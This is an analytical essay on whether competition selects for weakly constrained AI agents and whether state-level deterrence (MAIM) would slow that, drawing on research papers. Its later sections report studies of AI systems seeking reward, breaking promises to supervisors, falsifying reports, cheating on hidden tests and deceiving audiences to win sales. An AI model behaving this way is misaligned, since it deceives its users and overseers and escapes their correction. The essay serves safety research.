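# State-level AI deterrence and selection pressure among deployed AI agents

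## Two arguments about AI competition from the same research center

In state-level AI deterrence, governments try to keep one another from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Selection pressure among AI agents arises when companies, households and armed forces copy, buy and keep agents with certain traits more than others, which spreads those traits over time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, has written an influential paper on each subject. In 2023 he argued that competition would favor AI agents that work against human interests. Two years later, he and two co-authors argued that great powers can use threats to restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects. It is not obvious that restraint between governments would affect selection among agents.

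A deployed AI agent is an AI system in actual use, rather than still in training, that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, a chatbot replies to its user, while an agent can also use outside tools, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents on the user's behalf. Their data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, whose active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of those users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. At the start of June, Codex had over 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers other than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August, the head of Codex was announcing 20 million, according to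 *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Some of that increase may have come from OpenAI merging Codex into ChatGPT in the meantime. In the wider economy, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that only 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

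### The 2023 and 2025 papers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that the most influential agents of the future will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and may become a dominant force in AI development as competition among companies and militaries weakens safety measures. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to, and counts many cases in which an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless. Selection requires only that agents differ, that later agents resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. Even if some developers build agents that look after human interests, others will build agents that do so less, and Hendrycks expects the latter to win. The strength of the selection pressure depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many varied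 AIs there are, and how intense economic or international competition becomes. Hendrycks therefore asked companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale and "extinguish competitive pressures", as well as to fund safety research and withhold rights from AIs for some decades.

An agent's fitness is the rate at which it spreads relative to its rivals. The market for programming agents is a small example. In the four weeks to August 10, 2026, Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code, Anthropic's competing agent, by 5.2%, according to figures from the tracking firm TickerTrends reported by Huxiu. Codex was the fitter agent over those four weeks, though Claude Code had been pulling ahead from February to June. The difference in growth is no evidence that Codex was better or safer. It is not good evidence about the agents' traits either, because Claude Code had already won most of the developers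 who were easy to convert, and Codex could draw on ChatGPT's audience. Selection pressure covers only the part of such a difference that comes from the agents' own traits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is about competition between states over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. The paper proposes a strategy in three parts: deterrence among the great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, in which a state uses AI to strengthen its own economy and military. The deterrence part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a regime in which sabotage by rivals, or the prospect of it, defeats any state's bid for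 AI dominance. A state has reason to stop a rival's bid because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think sabotage is fairly easy, with methods ranging from covert hacking to strikes on data centers. They most want to prevent an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design the next generation of AIs, and they think running one at full speed would likely lead to loss of control. They say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that if states maintain it carefully, the result may be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and prevents many of the ways of losing control.

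They also say they are describing this dynamic, not calling for attacks on data centers. Still, the remedy has changed since 2023, when Hendrycks emphasized cooperation. In the later paper, a voluntary moratorium is an aspiration at best, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification or the threat of force, some states would go ahead anyway.

### Erosion of control

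The 2025 paper cites the 2023 paper in two places. One is an appendix entry on whether AIs should have rights. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against granting them because natural selection would favor AIs over humans, which repeats the 2023 title almost word for word, and because AI populations with rights could grow without limit. The more important citation is in a passage headed "Erosion of Control", which describes the gradual loss of human control as competition makes people hand decisions to AI and then depend on it. This is one of three routes by which humans might lose control of AI. The others are a person deliberately releasing a dangerous agent and a runaway intelligence recursion. The passage also takes some of its wording from the 2023 paper. Hendrycks had written that companies and countries which "resist or barter with these trends" would lose to those that align with them,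 and in the 2025 passage, firms align with market pressures because they cannot barter with them.

The passage begins with firms under pressure to automate, because a firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind competitors that allow it. Having people check the AI's work does not help the firm keep up, since the checking mainly reveals that business now moves faster than people can follow. Replacing human managers then looks inevitable, although nobody set out to give up authority.

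This dependence then reinforces itself. Once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. AI systems first handle emails and administration, and later run complex projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for any human to manage. As these AI systems make the economy more complicated, people entrust them with more critical decisions.

Shutting AI down then becomes too disruptive, because essential infrastructure and markets run on it, livelihoods depend on them, and people have lost the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the situation to the power grid, which a society could shut down in principle but not in practice.

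Authority is the last thing people hand over to AIs, and the military is the clearest example. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would leave them outmatched, so it keeps the AI. People make many small decisions, each of which seems sensible because it saves time or money, and together these decisions give AIs effective control without any AI seizing it.

This is thin evidence. The passage contains no data or dates, and it assumes that competitive pressure outweighs every reason for a firm to go slowly, such as liability, bad experiences with the technology, or customers who want a human. Figures from 2026 fit its opening step at some companies, but an economy that cannot switch off its agents is still a forecast. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use is nearly universal inside OpenAI, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic disclosed in May that Claude could produce more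 than 80% of the company's code. But both companies are in the business of making agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, among American firms that use AI, 66% use it only to augment tasks and 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. That survey ended in January 2026, before most of the growth in Codex, so it probably understates current adoption.

The erosion passage also covers less than the 2023 argument it cites. In 2023 Hendrycks held that competition both pushes people to give up control and favors selfish traits in the AIs they give control to. The erosion passage concerns only the loss of control. Its argument would hold even if every agent were perfectly obedient, because it depends on how much people delegate, not on the agents' traits. The two processes can still reinforce each other. Selection can favor agents that are deeply embedded in a company's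 daily operations, because they are harder to remove. And a company that can no longer do without agents can usually still replace one with another, so selection among them continues.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter someone is to discourage an act by changing what they expect to get out of it. Deterrence by denial does this by making the act fail, as when a heavy lock leads a thief to expect that he can't take a bicycle. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but attaches a penalty, as when a thief could take the bicycle but expects that being arrested would outweigh having it.

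The Cold War had both kinds of deterrence. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to intercept incoming nuclear missiles, was an attempt at denial. Had it worked, a Soviet attack would have achieved little. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the program cost a great deal and that an impermeable defense proved out of reach. The superpowers relied instead on punishment, known as mutual assured destruction. Neither side could stop the other's missiles, but each could retaliate with its own, so a country that started a nuclear war would also be destroyed.

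MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but the resemblance can be misleading. Sabotaging a training run works largely by denial, because the targeted state loses its AI project while its cities remain intact. Only some of the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, such as those against assets unrelated to AI, are punishment in the ordinary sense.

Either kind of deterrence requires someone to deter. A threat works on a government that is weighing a decision, has heard the threat and believes it. Accordingly, Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence as constraining the intent of superpowers, and they want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. In selection among agents, nobody decides that selfish agents should spread. Millions of users choose whichever agent does the job, and on the 2023 account the agents need not intend anything either. This is a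 reason to expect that threats between states will not affect selection.

Deterrence could also weaken selection pressure. Hendrycks names international competition as one cause of intense selection pressure, and a successful deterrence regime would ease that competition somewhat. Governments that no longer feared a rival's sudden breakthrough might be less eager to rush loosely controlled agents into their armed forces, or more willing to accept rules that slow their own companies down. This is uncertain, because MAIM as its proposers describe it rules out bids for dominance but leaves states free to compete by using AI in their economies and militaries.

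Deterrence might delay the next generation of models, which would affect how capable agents are and how soon they arrive. It would not by itself affect which of the available agents people prefer. An agent that cuts corners could keep its whole advantage over a scrupulous one if both improved more slowly. Suppose the threats work, so that every great power expects rivals to wreck a bid for AI dominance and none attempts one, while companies keep selling agents and users keep replacing them. Would an agent that breaks its rules when that is advantageous then spread any more slowly, relative to an agent that never breaks them, than it would have without the threats?

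## How competition selects among deployed AI agents

Whether threats between governments would slow the spread of rule-breaking agents depends on why those agents would spread. Hendrycks attributes their spread to natural selection in the literal sense, since natural selection doesn't require genes.

### Variation, retention and differential fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks calls variation (agents differ), retention (later agents resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some spread faster). A population that meets all three will change over time, whether or not anyone wants it to.

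Agents vary because their users want different things from them. Hendrycks imagines companies that give an agent a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and "side-constraints" on how to pursue it. A careful company forbids its agent to break the law, while a less responsible one only tells it not to get caught. Both agents could run on the same model, so even a market with few suppliers can hold many kinds of agent. Openly shared models already vary widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and adapt them. These are models rather than agents in use, and the count leaves out the proprietary models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

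Retention is the easiest condition to meet, because software can be copied perfectly. In his lecture slides on the paper, Hendrycks adds that traits can also pass on less exactly, when developers modify an existing model, when they train a new one from scratch with data and designs that worked before, or when AIs learn to imitate other AIs. The Hugging Face study traced inheritance through family trees of models and found that models in the same family resemble one another significantly. A business that switches to a newer model may also keep its old instructions and permissions, including any lax rules.

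Hendrycks illustrates differential fitness with web browsers. Microsoft's market power gave Internet Explorer a head start, but it worked badly with modern websites and people stopped using it. Chrome spread instead, and Microsoft's next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users can likewise switch from one AI agent to another, and competitors can copy whatever sells. Accuracy and low cost help an agent spread, but so does merely seeming useful or being inconvenient to switch off.

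The most important trait here is how firmly an agent keeps to its rules. According to Hendrycks, an agent able to break the law may seldom do so, but it will outperform a law-abiding agent when a violation would help and nobody would notice. This is plausible, but an agent that misjudges its chances of getting caught could lose its user more than its violations gained. Some users will also pay more for an agent that cannot cheat, because they can trust it not to cheat them.

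The appendix to the 2023 paper gives stricter conditions, following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must itself cause some of the difference in how widely agents spread, and new versions must inherit it without bias, meaning that the way people make them doesn't push the trait in one direction. Agents on a market may well fail this last requirement, because developers try to correct misbehavior between versions.

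### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes in any population, biological or not. Its simple form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in each agent, z̄ is the average across all agents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one cycle to the next. For each agent, w is the number of copies in use in the next cycle per copy in use now, and w̄ is the average of w across the market. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if agents with more of the trait spread faster, negative if they spread more slowly, and zero if there is no relation.

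The equation shows why Lewontin's conditions matter. If all agents are alike or spread at the same rate, the covariance is zero and selection changes nothing. The simple form assumes perfect retention, while the full equation adds a second term for changes between an agent and its successors, such as those a developer makes by retraining a model.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a market contains two variants of an agent. The strongly constrained variant never breaks its rules, and the weakly constrained variant breaks them when doing so is advantageous. In each replacement cycle, users review which agent they run and may switch. The weakly constrained variant starts with 10% of the market and spreads 5% faster per cycle than the other.

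Let z be 1 for a weakly constrained agent and 0 for a strongly constrained one, so z̄ is the share of agents that are weakly constrained. Let w be 1.05 for a weakly constrained agent and 1 for a strongly constrained one. If the weakly constrained share starts at 10%, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.0045, and w̄ is 1.005. Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives a rise of about 0.45 percentage points in the first cycle, to 10.45%.

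Few people would notice such a change, but it compounds. The ratio of weakly to strongly constrained agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each cycle. Weakly constrained agents hold half the market once the ratio has grown ninefold, to 1 to 1. This takes about 45 cycles, since 1.05^45 is almost exactly 9.

| Replacement cycles | Odds, weakly to strongly constrained | Weakly constrained share |
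|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 45 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 60 | 2.08 | 67% |
| 90 | 8.97 | 90% |

Growth in the market as a whole doesn't affect the odds, which depend only on how fast one variant spreads relative to the other. If users review their agents every month, 45 cycles take less than four years. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put one round of training and deployment at roughly three months to a year, so 45 rounds would take between 11 and 45 years. But the replacement cycle may well be shorter than that, because users can switch between agents already on sale without waiting for the next round.

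The result also depends on retention, meaning how many weakly constrained agents stay that way from one cycle to the next. Developers might find some of them each cycle and retrain them to keep their rules. If weakly constrained agents hold 10% of the market, retraining a little over 4% of them per cycle would cancel their advantage and keep their share at 10%. A small advantage is therefore dangerous only if developers fail to find and retrain enough of these agents.

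### What makes selection intense

Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions so easily that the only open question is how strong the selection will be. He argues that anyone who considers natural selection negligible has to show that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few kinds of them, and that competition will be weak.

Evolution depends on the number of generations, and faster adaptation fits more of them into a year. Hendrycks expects that AIs could eventually pass through several in minutes. AIs also need not wait for chance mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, successors inherit what earlier models learned. In agent-directed evolution, agents themselves control where to search for improvements. The worked example is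 purely Darwinian, so it may understate how fast agents could change. Some changes do not even require a new model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents can adapt to information in their context, and that evolving an agent's prompts can change its behavior even faster. It also notes that the need to compete or cooperate with other adaptive agents could strengthen selection further.

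Selection depends on variety because it can act only on existing differences among agents. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. In the example, likewise, the weakly constrained share rises by less than half a percentage point per cycle when it is at 10%, but by about 1.2 points when the market is evenly split. If weakly constrained agents had started at 1%, they would have needed about 94 cycles to reach half the market. A market with many variants is also more likely to contain one with a larger advantage.

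Competition determines how large an advantage weakly constrained agents have. A company with comfortable profits can keep a scrupulous agent that finishes slightly fewer jobs, but it may feel that it can't if it is about to lose its customers. If stronger competition raised the advantage in the example from 5% to 10%, weakly constrained agents would reach half the market in 23 cycles instead of 45.

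Rivalry between states is only one source of the competition that selects among agents. Two accounting firms in the same town that both use agents will compete for clients whatever their government's relations with other governments. Technology and commerce also largely determine how fast developers release new versions and how many variants they offer. International rivalry matters most for armed forces and for the rules that governments set for their own companies. Elsewhere, selection could remain strong even if relations between the great powers were excellent.

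### Domestication

The most developed objection comes from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet breeders have mostly produced meek, obedient animals, because they stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AIs will undergo it in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts the selfishness typical of blind selection in the wild.

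Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs greatly from the standard biological case. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose strict conditions Hendrycks also uses. It treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in traits lead to small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Organisms mostly change by small random steps, whereas engineers introduce many changes on purpose and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Companies also borrow from each other, so AI lineages merge as well as branch.

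Neither difference is very reassuring in the example. A complete redesign can break the line of inheritance, but borrowing lets a profitable trait spread from one company's agents to another's, possibly faster than inheritance would. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on whether selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight. They call a population domesticated while humans control its reproduction, and feral once it regains that control. Today's AIs are domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if AIs ever copied themselves and competed without supervision.

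Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition does not have to favor dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, thanks to passengers who care about safety, better engineering and regulation. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. But a plane crash is public, and it kills the airline's own customers. When an agent breaks a rule for its user's benefit, the user may gain, someone else may be harmed, and the violation may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings poorly.

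The domestication argument is a good reply to the idea that markets will breed agents with a drive for survival and dominance, since few buyers want that. It is a weaker reply to the concern that markets will select for weakly constrained agents. Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated does not mean safe. Breeders get what they select for, and some have wanted vicious fighting dogs. Similarly, a company that wants results and does not ask how its agent obtained them can select for weak constraints, even in agents with no wish to survive or dominate.

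Researchers also disagree about how much control people have when so many of them are doing the selecting. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Where anyone can copy and modify a model, they think the situation is closer to an ecosystem than to breeding. Companies may select for docility, while downstream platforms select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that breeders with many different tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. This is true of traits on which tastes differ, but buyers who want quite different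 things from their agents may still all prefer the one that finishes more jobs.

Boudry also observes that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining their models, which makes deception a disadvantage. This argument relies on the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes between one version and the next. Whether retraining is enough depends on what the companies can detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that breeders of complex AIs can test only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures, and that usefulness trades off against controllability. A company that trains away visible rule-breaking could be left with agents that break rules only in situations its tests do not cover.

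### Human choice and the missing model

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a simpler version of the breeding objection. He argued that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants any more than they want ruthless employees. People can also reward AIs for good work, much as contracts do, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. His main objection was that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments without testing it with formal models, which are common in evolutionary biology and economics.

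Hendrycks answers the point about human choice in the appendix to his paper, arguing that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is unhelpful here because competition determines what people select. A manager nominally in control picks whichever agent keeps the company in business, even if the manager would ideally want a different one. Developers who breed selfishness out of their agents may lose to those who do not. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against its flaws. Hendrycks therefore concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

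Hendrycks's most vivid example is of military commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AIs if they give them more autonomy, and certain defeat if they do not. They may accept the risk, although none of them wants an uncontrollable weapon. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on his paper with Friederich, Boudry (2025) argues that national rivalry is unlikely to produce selfish AIs, since even hostile states have no use for AIs that turn against their makers. But this only shows what states prefer, and Hendrycks's commanders may take the risk despite having the same preference.

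The appendix shows that people's choices are not free, but not that competition pushes those choices toward selfish agents. Competition forces a company to offer what its customers, insurers and regulators reward. If they reward agents that keep the rules, a company that sells rule-breaking agents goes out of business, as careless airlines have. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore also requires showing that rule-breaking is profitable.

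Formal models of the kind Cowen wanted now exist, and they make this dependence explicit. In the model of Lo and Zhao, an AI can provide a service to humans, which costs it a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise use to multiply, or it can spend everything on multiplying. People try to reward the helpful AIs but sometimes confuse the two. They reward a helpful AI with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, and the reward is worth a fraction B of an AI's normal growth. If people do better than chance, selection favors fully helpful AIs whenever:

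(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If people cannot tell the two apart, s is one half, the left side is zero, and selection favors zero helpfulness. The same logic applies to the earlier example, although keeping rules is not the same as providing a service. Suppose keeping the rules reduces an agent's growth by 5%, and users reward good conduct with extra business worth 10%. Users must then identify the right agent at least 75% of the time for the reward to offset the lost growth. In this model, Cowen is right if people judge well enough and their rewards are large enough. Otherwise, pleasing people does not guarantee good conduct.

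Some helpfulness can survive as insurance even when ordinary rewards are too small to offset the disadvantage of helping, c. All copies of a model may fail together, for example when their shared hardware breaks down, and people may prefer to restore the AIs that helped them. Without ordinary rewards, the helpful share of behavior cannot exceed the chance of such a failure in each generation divided by c. If that chance is 2% and c is 5%, the limit is 40%, even if people judge helpfulness perfectly. The insurance is also less useful to AIs that can recover without human help.

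Lo and Zhao also find that people have a reason to let others check how AIs behave, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits from better AIs, including people who never check. If too many people do this, the reward for good conduct disappears. Cowen's observation that people choose which AIs to reproduce does not solve this problem, because each user may choose sensibly and still check less than the market as a whole needs.

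Selection can also act strongly against rule-breaking. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. A lineage that always finishes the task grows fastest where the environment rewards only that. But if the environment sometimes rewards only obedience, for every copy at once, the lineage dies out the first time this happens. In their example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations, and the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. In real markets, a scandal seldom removes every copy of a commercial agent. Still, a supplier whose customers all run the same model could lose many customers over one serious violation, which counts against the steady 5% advantage in the worked example.

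### The premise that carries the weight

Meeting Lewontin's conditions proves little. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that meet them, and he does not claim that all of these are dangerous. Showing that competition constrains human choices is not enough either, for the reason given above. His argument depends mainly on the premise that weakly constrained agents spread faster even after accounting for all the ways users, courts and developers respond to their violations. In terms of the Price equation, the premise is that the covariance between weak constraints and spread is positive and that retraining does not cancel it.

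That premise is probably true of some kinds of rule-breaking and false of others. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose customers, so selection should work against it. But an agent that quietly breaks a law to its user's profit, at the expense of people who never find out, is likely to spread. It is harder to predict whether agents that deceive their own users will spread, because users want to avoid them but may not recognize them. Experiments on competing models can help show which traits buyers reward. The 5% advantage in the worked example is an assumption, and it could become a disadvantage in a market where users reliably noticed violations and cared about them.

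## Evidence on whether competition favors harmful traits in AI agents

The experiments relevant to whether weakly constrained agents spread faster cover three different processes. In training, an automated grader selects among the behaviors of a single model, while in a market, customers select among agents. Agents in a group can also produce bad results through their interactions, without anyone selecting among them. Hendrycks's premise is mainly about markets, where there is the least evidence.

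### Selection during training

Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

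Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts implying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents had to contrast the grader with someone else because, in early trials with a single authority, models inferred that everyone shared that authority's preference. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

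They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The checkpoints differed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. This suggests that the later models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to documents about authority in general.

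The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish a programming job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents had implied that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% when these preferences were reversed. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint resembles the weakly constrained variant in the worked example because it kept its promise mostly when the documents implied that the grader rewarded honesty.

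But OpenAI's customers don't use intermediate checkpoints without safety training, and even among these checkpoints the increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. The result also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It also matters what the training rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The grader's influence over a choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

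One explanation for reward-seeking is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a task-specific trick. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed this kind of reasoning into Trait Selection Decomposition, a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several models and training setups. The method also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work on every task. If so, the broad training that makes an agent useful for many jobs could also make it more prone to reward-seeking.

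A harmful trait can also spread in training when the grader does not reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this with the Price equation. In their version, the population is the set of answers a model might give, and an answer's fitness is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers, and added a hint from another person to each question. When the hints were right no more than a quarter of the time, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint. Adding up the covariance between fitness and hint-following over training gave nearly the same change as measuring the model's behavior directly.

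Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet breeding program for silver foxes. The breeders selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. The comparison makes Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument less reassuring, because even breeders in full control may get traits they never chose. However, the arithmetic experiment used a very small model, and the method accounts for changes after they happen but does not forecast them.

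Developers can partly forecast how training will change a model's behavior. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted changes in each behavior from how common it was before training and how much the reward favored it. After fitting a single constant on one training run, the developers predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They then adjusted the rewards to suppress habits they disliked, such as unnecessary formatting. This supports Boudry's point that companies can breed bad behavior out, at least when it is as easy to spot as formatting.

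Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The open model GPT-OSS-20B also improved on alignment tests that were not part of its training, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

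These experiments concern changes between one version of a model and the next, the second term of the Price equation, and they show that this term can be positive or negative. If customers in the worked example had no preference between the variants, but retraining turned 1% of strongly constrained agents into weakly constrained ones in every cycle, the weakly constrained share would still rise from 10% to half the market in 59 cycles. Competition might contribute by pushing developers to reward finished tasks and spend less time checking how models finish them, but none of the experiments tested this, because none put companies in competition.

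### Selection by customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to testing what customers reward. They tuned language models to win over simulated audiences by marketing products, campaigning for votes, or posting on social media. In all three settings, the tuned models became more successful but also behaved worse.

| Setting | Gain in success | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
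| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. If tuning for success makes an agent less likely to follow its side-constraints, even Hendrycks's careful company could end up with a deceptive sales agent without asking for one.

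The percentages are relative changes, so their importance depends on the starting rates. An increase of 188.6% would take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 posts in 100 to about 58. Deception and sales rose together, but that does not prove that deception increased sales. Livelier writing could have won the sales, with deception increasing alongside it, much as the habit of following hints did in the arithmetic experiment. The distinction may matter little for forecasting the next round of tuning, but it matters a great deal for a remedy, because a company could penalize deception and lose few sales if deception wasn't causing them.

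Cowen's prediction that AIs will evolve to please people fits these results, but here the models pleased their audiences partly by saying things that were untrue. Real customers may also punish lies more than simulated audiences do. A shopper who discovers a lie can return the product, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and the shop may then decide that its sales agent costs more than it earns. That response will be weaker for a false claim about how a vitamin pill works than for one about the color of a coat, because shoppers are less likely to discover it.

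El and Zou's experiment also differed from a market for agents because it used the audience's response to change the models, whereas customers in a market replace one model with another. The customer for a sales agent is normally the shop, not the shopper. A shop that sees only the sales figures would have reason to keep the more deceptive agent, but one that also reads the advertisements might not. The results therefore make it plausible that deception and commercial success go together, but they don't show how many shops would read the advertisements.

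Evidence from real products is sparse and hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues mention that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model built tricks into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI released the model anyway, so a high rate of cheating in tests does not necessarily keep a model off the market. The release is not evidence that customers preferred the cheating, which they may never have seen, or that GPT-5.6 Sol would have sold less without it.

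### Bad outcomes among interacting agents

Groups of agents can fail their users even if each agent is trying to help. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated a laboratory in which 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared one AI service budget, which was too small for all the jobs. Each researcher told only their own agent how important their jobs were, by mentioning deadlines and the consequences of missing them. The agents could find and message one another, so they could in principle have worked out which jobs mattered most.

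With eight or sixteen users, these teams did worse than both single-agent arrangements that Paliskara and colleagues used for comparison, including one in which a coordinator received every user's request. The researchers argue that this happened because no agent in a team took responsibility for setting priorities across the whole budget. They tested this explanation by adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. A lead instructed to rank jobs by value supplied the missing priorities in all but the largest teams. Users could keep their own agents, so nobody had to find agents with better traits.

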